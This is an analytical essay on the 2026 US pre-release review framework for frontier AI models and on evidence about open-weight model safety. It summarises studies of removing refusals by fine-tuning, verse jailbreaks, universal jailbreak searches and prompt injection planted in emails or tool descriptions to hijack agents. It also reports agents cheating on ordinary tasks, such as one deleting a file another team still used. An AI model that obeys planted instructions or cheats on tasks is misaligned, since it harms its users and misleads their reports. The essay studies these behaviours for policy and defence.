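By 2026 the administration wanted to see some models before their release. On May 21, Trump declined to sign an early version of an order. PBS reported that he disliked the text and did not want to hinder the American lead over China. The revised version he signed on June 2 gave the government at most 30 days with a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process:

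1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in consultation with other officials.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
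4. The developer and the government choose which partners get early access.

The last step is partly defensive, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital or power company fix them before attackers can use the same model. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

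The order does not mention open weights. It refers to "AI models" in general and rules out any mandatory licence for their "development, publication, release, or distribution". Under this wording, an open-weight model that passed the threshold could become a covered frontier model, though its developer could still decline to take part. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) noted that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined, so much depended on the process officials designed afterwards.

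The threshold is based on what a model can do in cyberspace, which is closer to the actual concern than training compute or openness. But whether a model qualifies doesn't depend on how good its safeguards are. Officials might test safeguards during the 30 days, but the order doesn't require them to or set a standard for passing. The order also leaves out the biological and chemical risks that the 2023 order included.

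The order's position on openness is less clear than a July remark by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, suggests. He told reporters that the order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction", which appears to refer to open-source software, since the order creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. In its report on the remark, Semafor also wrote that a senior official had left open the possibility of separate action on open-source AI models because of concerns about China.

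### The framework shown to companies in August

The administration presented the finished framework to AI companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it. Everything known about its contents therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The table compares the public order with what Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* and Fortune (2026) reported from these sources.

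| | Executive order (public text) | Framework (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days, with the model as close to launch as possible |
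| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Various administration officials conduct the review |
| Security during review | Protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | Secure storage, access logs and limits on employee access |
| Obligation | Voluntary, with no licensing | Voluntary |

If these reports are accurate, the framework added a condition about openness that was not in the order. An open and a closed model could get the same score on the NSA's benchmarks, and the government would ask to review only the closed one.

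Openness was the only condition in the definition that a company could easily apply to itself, because the others were vague. Axios' sources said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. According to Xinhua, people familiar with the framework thought that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably need review, but that developers and the White House might disagree about others.

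The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. This assurance is narrow because it covers only the period when the government could do least about a model. Before release, open models depend on the exclusion, which officials were already reconsidering. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the August 4 meeting told companies they might add open-weight models. Xinhua's sources likewise expected that a jump in capability could bring open models into the review later.

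### Arguments over the exclusion

One argument for leaving open-weight models out of the order is that they are released differently. The order assumes that a company gives a model to the government, then to trusted partners, and then to everyone else. Closed models are often released in similar stages, but publishing weights usually makes a model available to everyone at once. A university group or a project with contributors in several countries would also find it difficult to limit employee access.

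This supports adapting the procedure much more than skipping it. An open-weight developer finishes its model before uploading the weights, so a 30-day test can take place in between. DeepSeek's new policy, which includes a separate approval for open-weight release, shows that a developer can build such a step into its schedule.

Competition is a more serious concern. Fortune reported the view that the exclusion could help companies catch up with the leaders by giving them fewer regulatory obstacles. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. A month's delay can matter when a Chinese rival doesn't have to wait.

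However, the review is voluntary and intended for models near the frontier, so most small developers would never reach the threshold. Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Exclusion can also be a disadvantage, because a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one that the government had examined. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described a gap in coverage that had begun to matter for banks, payment firms and merchants.

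A third argument is that a review is less useful when there is no further check after release. A process that relies on continuing cooperation suits closed models better, because their developers can still fix problems that officials find after launch.

The lack of a later checkpoint is also the main argument against excluding open-weight models from the review, because only a test before release can affect whether people get the model at all. The reported framework applied the review only to models that developers could still correct after launch. Early access for trusted partners may also be more valuable for open weights, since attackers will soon have the same model without account monitoring or filters.

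A test before release can be useful without leading to a ban. If officials found that a model adds little to what people can already download, the developer could publish it with more confidence. If they found a dangerous capability, the developer could still remove it, delay the release or offer only hosted access. But the June order gives the government no power to require these steps, so an open-weight review would depend on developers taking bad results seriously.

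Fortune observed that the framework's exclusion of open weights would seem to leave out the models that worried Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including open weights would probably not have solved this, because the framework relies on developers choosing to cooperate with the US government, which laboratories in a rival country are unlikely to do. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. CAISI can test Chinese models after publication, which can help American users protect themselves but is too late to stop the release.

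That is a reason to expect less from the framework, but it doesn't really support exempting American developers. The strongest argument for the exemption is that a delay could drive users to Chinese competitors, whose models nobody in Washington reviewed before release. The strength of that argument depends on how long the review takes and how often it finds something that developers missed. The government has published no evidence on either.

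### Whether the exclusion still applies

The exclusion may have been short-lived. On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to add open-weight models to the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. According to PYMNTS' account of the article, this would reverse or at least soften the position officials had given companies earlier that month. The change would also bring the framework closer to the order's public text. Capability would determine which models the government wants to see, and openness would affect how the review works.

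Since then, the public has had little way to check whether the change took effect. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the White House had not released the text.

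The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unresolved question. Conner also disputes how voluntary the arrangement is, calling it a "de facto" licensing system. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but some industry representatives told reporters in August that releasing a model without the review would be risky. A company may therefore feel obliged to take part even though no law requires it.

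Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmarks than for the scope of the framework. Publishing the NSA's test questions could help developers train for them or give attackers ideas. Stating whether the framework includes open-weight models would carry neither risk. Without that statement, an American developer planning to release a powerful open-weight model cannot tell from public documents whether the government expects to see it first.

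The administration's broader support for open models is also uncertain. In August the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission does not restrict open models, but it fits poorly with the Action Plan's claim a year earlier that they have strategic value.

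On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. It argued that these models benefit companies across the economy, partly by lowering AI costs. Congress could protect those benefits and still require tests before release, since a 30-day review would delay a download without preventing it. Deciding whether to let officials block a release after a bad result would be harder. NTIA wanted to keep that power available, but the June order does not provide it.

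## What releasing the weights does to safeguards

A power to block releases is only worth having if publishing a model's weights makes the model much more dangerous. There is good evidence that publishing them removes most of the model's protection. A regulator can therefore get useful information about a model's risk from whether its weights are open, and that information matters more as models become more capable.

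### What the developer gives up

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer enforce filters, prevent retraining, monitor use or recall copies. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

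The hardest of these problems to work around is that released weights can't be recalled. When Casper and colleagues were writing, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from the repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A repository can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere. Repairs are difficult for the same reason, because an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope people switch, while a company with a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. Copies also spread across borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

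Not every user can retrain a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, who run a model as they find it, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. Modifying the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced organisations can do it. But once one team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, ordinary users can download the unsafe version.

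Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, so a company that publishes weights accepts most of this argument. The framework's one qualification is that its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, compared with a closed release. They are concerned about deliberate misuse and accidental damage to a model's safeguards.

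### How well refusals survive tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, but have tested them against different attacks and scored them differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine tampering threats. Two simulate ordinary customisation with harmless data, six deliberately train the model towards harmful behaviour, and one alters the model's internal activations while it runs.

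The benchmark uses StrongREJECT to score a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are more compliant, specific and convincing. It uses MMLU-Pro to test general knowledge and reasoning. For each pairing of a model and a threat, an automated search tried 40 configurations. Hossain and colleagues then reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

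The limit on lost ability makes the results more realistic, because a badly impaired model may agree to any request but would not be much help to a criminal. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, one attack raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Very little of the effect of safety training survived the attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had substantial safety training, ended up in the same range as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

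Model families differed in some ways, but the differences are hard to interpret as differences in safety. In the Qwen3 family, models that the developer had further trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them scored lower after tampering than the raw versions. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its raw counterpart, partly because it refused more often and partly because its harmful answers were of lower quality. In the Llama family, the further-trained version scored higher than the raw one. The two refused at similar rates, but the further training had made the model better at answering requests, including harmful ones.

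Larger models did not resist attacks any better. Under one attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hossain and colleagues tested only two models of the larger size and ran fewer attacks on them, so this result is preliminary. Harmless customisation also raised the scores of many models, though much less than deliberate attacks did.

Defences helped very little. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. One, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others badly damaged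 the Llama models' abilities and still left them easy to misuse.

The defences did better against a short training run on mostly harmless data. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help against accidents and careless attackers, but under a full-strength attack scores stayed at 0.82 or above. Later work has also broken many fine-tuning defences that their inventors had reported to be far more durable.

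The benchmark's main gaps are that it tests only defences designed to preserve refusals and that nearly all of its models are small by current standards. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to convincing answers, which may be incorrect, so a high score is better evidence that a model will comply than that its answers are useful.

### Capability once the refusals are gone

Suppose one open-weight model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and another refuses 70%. The first is much safer when people run the models as downloaded. But an attacker who can retrain both will get almost no refusals from either. The more dangerous model is then the one with more knowledge and ability, which could easily be the one that originally refused 99% of dangerous requests.

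Developers have often used refusal rates to estimate the harm an open release might do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise this practice because it tests only the version the developer released. In OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning test of gpt-oss-120b, they trained copies of the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

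Retraining reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Of OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 on only one, by one point, and did worse on the rest. Its lead over the other open-weight models was often small. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web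 browsing.

In the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, the original model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training improved its scores only slightly. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. They mismanaged their time, struggled with their tools and gave up on promising approaches. The model's limited ability constrained misuse here, and the safeguards made no difference.

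The study may not have tested a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look comparatively more dangerous than it was. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it published enough detail for outsiders to see these weaknesses. The study is still a much better guide to an open release than a refusal rate would have been.

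The comparison with 2025 models is now out of date, especially for cybersecurity. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a study in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model's refusal rate would be a very poor measure of that danger.

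Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get from it. Developers can judge a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, as long as these work. A capability that is acceptable behind those controls may therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight model. Refusal rates still help estimate casual misuse, at least until someone uploads a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

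### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data may last longer than refusal training, because an attacker cannot uncover knowledge that the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text filtered to remove material on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, and an optional second stage used a small classifier to restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

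The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, chosen to be harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

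The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the main rival defence.

Ten thousand steps of training took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing time. Creating the benchmark and the collection of documents behind it cost more than $200,000, and even that material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous information. If the researchers are right, filtering forces an attacker to get expert knowledge, which many would-be attackers lack,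 from somewhere else.

The method has several weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people could use the same search tool themselves, although a model might still help a novice understand what it finds.
- None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.
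- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for propensities. Removing toxic text from the training data, for instance, does not reliably stop a model from producing it.
- The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of laboratory work.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It reused a filter for hazardous material on gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the same cuts. After they removed the refusals from both models, the two performed about equally well on biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, but it shows that a developer can filter its data without gaining much protection.

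Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it covers a whole scientific field. They note that developers often don't disclose how much they removed, which makes results hard to compare. Cybersecurity may be harder to filter than biology, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. A regulator could reasonably give a developer credit for filtering, but only after testing how much of the targeted knowledge remains in the model and how easily further training could restore the rest.

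### How far open models trail closed ones

If capability determines most of the risk, the speed at which open-weight models catch up with closed ones matters a great deal. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack capability. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

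Both ends of the newer range come from GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert level, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks. On one that required a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of the gap between models than of how well an attack would succeed against a real company.

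Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The Decoder reported in August that Chinese models had also trailed American ones in CAISI's tests, although both groups were improving.

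The gap looks smaller for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures, from December 3. It puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

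No single number describes the lag in every field, and an average can hide sudden changes. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

The lag of four to seven months gives defenders with early access to a strong closed model some time to repair weaknesses, but it is too short for a government that needs nine months to confirm a danger and write a rule. If open developers keep publishing at the current pace, a filter on today's best closed model delays access to its capabilities by only about half a year.

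On the other hand, openness is a weaker sign of danger because open-weight models lag behind the most capable closed models. They tend to have weaker safeguards but also less ability to cause harm, and a regulator looking only at openness would miss their lower capability.

### What narrows the difference

Closed models can still be tampered with. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override refusals, and Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training got past the provider's checks. A closed model with a permissive fine-tuning service could therefore be easier to misuse than the label "closed" suggests.

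The provider can still improve its checks or end the service, as OpenAI is doing. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a good reason to ask what customers can do to a closed model, but it doesn't make closed and open-weight releases equivalent.

Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could strip out its safeguards as easily as those of an open model, and would probably have a more capable model than any available for download. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers and that some of the necessary improvements, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. The risk of theft depends on a company's security, which a rule based on openness would not measure. But a company can work to prevent theft, whereas publishing the weights is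 certain to give everyone access.

Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can study an open-weight model without anyone watching, then use what they learn to find flaws in similar closed ones.

Open weights also have considerable value for safety. *TamperBench* required access to the weights of 21 models, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so others could study how filtering works. AISI says some of its research on model transparency needs open weights. When weights are open, outside researchers don't need the developer's permission to publish an unwelcome result.

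According to The Decoder, Hugging Face relied on open-weight models while fending off an attack. Defenders can keep using such a model if a provider changes its terms, and it may cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Attackers can make the same savings, and nobody has established which side gains more.

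These benefits are a good reason to be careful about restricting open weights, but they don't make the safeguards harder to remove. A developer can keep many of the benefits while giving defenders a head start. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

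## Whether robustness varies more by developer or by openness

Anyone able to retrain a downloaded model can remove its refusals, whichever company made it. But many people who might misuse AI can only type prompts, which they can also do with a closed model. Whether they succeed depends on how well the model resists jailbreaks. In the tests published so far, a model's developer predicts this resistance much better than whether its weights are public. Open-weight models still did worse on average in the broadest comparison. It is hard to say how much of that difference comes from openness, because few developers release both kinds of model.

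### The same attack on open and closed models

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models from nine developers would answer harmful requests written in verse. Each attack was a single text message, and the models ran with their providers' default safety settings. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They also had DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. Three open-weight models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and people checked a sample of the judgments.

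The attack success rate was 62% for the hand-written poems and 43% for the converted ones, compared with 8% for the same 1,200 requests in plain prose. Bisconti and colleagues say the averages show no systematic advantage for closed models, but their own results contradict this. The table gives averages recalculated from their figures for each model, with 13 models counted as closed (all the Gemini, GPT-5, Claude and Grok models, plus Qwen3-Max and Magistral Medium) and the other 12 as open-weight.

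| Requests | Open-weight models: mean (range) | Closed models: mean (range) | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 in plain prose | 9.6% (0.8–22.0%) | 6.7% (0.8–22.9%) | 3 points |
| The same 1,200 converted to verse | 54.1% (8.9–76.7%) | 32.8% (0.6–77.2%) | 21 points |
| 20 hand-written poems | 76.3% (50–95%) | 48.8% (0–100%) | 27 points |

On average, closed models did clearly better than open-weight models against poems, but only slightly better on plain requests. Very few closed models scored near their group's average, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 hand-written poems, and GPT-5 nano to none of them. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average, was 37 points for the closed models and 13 for the open-weight ones.

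Robustness varies much more by developer than by openness. When harmful prompts were converted into poems, the average attack success rate was 5% for Anthropic's models, 9% for OpenAI's, 35% for xAI's, 66% for Google's, 71% for Mistral's and 72% for DeepSeek's. The three Google models, all closed, were within two points of each other.

The developer accounts for much more of the variation among the 25 scores than openness does. On the converted poems, the developer accounts for about 95% and openness for 15%, and on the hand-written poems, 79% and 20%. This comparison somewhat favours the developer, because sorting 25 models into nine groups will nearly always fit the data better than sorting them into two. A standard correction for the number of groups changes the figures for the hand-written poems to 68% and 17%, which is still a large difference.

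In this study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the converted poems, helped judge the answers and was one of the models tested, which could have distorted DeepSeek's score. However, DeepSeek's models also did badly on the poems that people wrote, with an average attack success rate of 92%.

### Differences among closed models

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, found similarly large differences when it compared four closed flagship models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more access than the poetry study did. The attacker could write the system prompt (a model's standing instructions), invent earlier turns of the conversation, supply tool results and send prepared follow-up messages. The attacker could not adapt an attack in response to a model's replies.

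The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and 500 that experts had put together, on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of those areas.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The experts found 385 and 231, respectively. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum cost for those two. Based on those minimums, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker who adapts to the models' replies might still jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But a rule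 based on openness would treat all four models alike, despite the differences in what they cost to break.

These differences mostly persisted between versions. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. xAI improved in biology, where the experts found 10 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall. A developer's record therefore seems a reasonable guide to its next model, although two versions per company are not much evidence.

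Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* also found a wide range among 15 closed models. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single-message attacks and from 8% to 88% for attacks spread over several messages. The length of the conversation mattered a great deal for some models. Against GPT-5.4, 3% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 25% of the longer attacks, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted the longer attacks better.

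Cisco also found that the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on. That difference, from one setting on one model, is larger than the average difference between open and closed models in the poetry study. The developer's name is therefore also a proxy for robustness, and can hide large differences between a company's products or even between configurations of the same product.

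### Differences among open-weight models

The MLCommons benchmark, which used known jailbreak techniques, produced comparable results for open-weight models. Almost all of its average resilience gap of 7.57 points came from the three smallest of the eight models: Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Their gaps averaged about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the gaps of the other five must have averaged roughly zero.

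Among the larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.3 points. The three with negative gaps were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Google therefore had one model in each size group, both open-weight. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between the groups as preliminary because they tested so few models. They also say they used Qwen 2.5 7B to tune the attacks, which may have made that model look weaker than it is.

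A negative gap can be misleading. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged. MLCommons used different requests and a fixed set of attacks, so both results can be correct. A model may resist a broad sample of older jailbreaks and still fail completely against a single effective one.

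MLCommons tested no closed models, so its benchmark cannot show whether open-weight models are less robust than closed ones. Maple and colleagues left closed models out partly to keep control of their prompts, which a hosted provider might have retained. They also worried that providers' terms of service might prohibit adversarial testing.

### Agents that use tools

The main evidence that open-weight models are more easily misused comes from tests of agents, AI systems that act through software, such as by sending emails or making payments. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In direct attacks, the user tried to get the agent to do something harmful. In indirect attacks, an honest user gave the agent an ordinary task, but an outsider had planted malicious instructions in something the agent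 would read, such as an email or tool description.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully achieved the harmful goal. Software verified this by checking the simulated accounts. The test included 1,878 direct attacks and 1,998 indirect ones. The researchers also gave the agents 2,806 ordinary tasks to measure their competence.

| Agent framework | Model | Weights | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
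|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 58.8% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 51.0% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | Open | 46.5% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | Closed | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.9% | 55.7% | 87.0% |
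| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 26.9% | 25.2% | 80.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-source models are easier to misuse directly. Results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro support this, since direct attacks succeeded against it 21 percentage points more often than against GPT-5.2 when both ran in the same framework (the software that connects a model to its tools). But gpt-oss-120b, the only other open-weight model, had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.2 for both kinds of attack.

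That doesn't make gpt-oss-120b safer. Chen and colleagues found that it went along with most attacks but often failed to carry them out, and it completed only 36% of ordinary tasks. In customer management, for example, planted instructions succeeded 9% of the time, but the model completed only 4% of ordinary tasks. In telecommunications, it was nearly as competent as GPT-5.2, completing 65% of ordinary tasks compared with 72%. Planted instructions worked on it more often there than on GPT-5.2 (53% compared with 43%), and direct attacks slightly less often (56% compared with 61%).

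The design of the attacks could also have affected the comparison. The researchers refined each attack until it worked on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own framework, then used the same attacks on every agent. Such attacks may work best on models closely related to GPT-5.1, which would make GPT-5.2 look worse in that framework. This might also partly explain why GPT-5.2 did so much better in OpenClaw, although Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's design.

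The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to explain this way, because nobody had tuned the attacks to it. The result is good evidence that this model is easy to misuse as an agent. But this is only one open-weight model, and DeepSeek also did badly in the poetry study compared with other open-weight developers. The weakness could easily be specific to DeepSeek and have little to do with publishing the weights.

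### Cheating as a separate tendency

Models from one company can also differ greatly when nobody is attacking them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

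Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All three are closed. The seven models with the lowest rates came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8%. The developer again mattered, but the rates for Google's own models differed by as much as 55 percentage points.

The cheating test measures how prone agents are to take shortcuts when the user wants an honest result. Its figures provide little evidence of resistance to misuse, where the user wants something harmful and the model should refuse.

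Gray Swan reports misuse separately, as the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will work. For biological weapons, that chance was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This roughly twofold difference is smaller than the difference in cheating, which Gemini 4 Neon did ten times as often.

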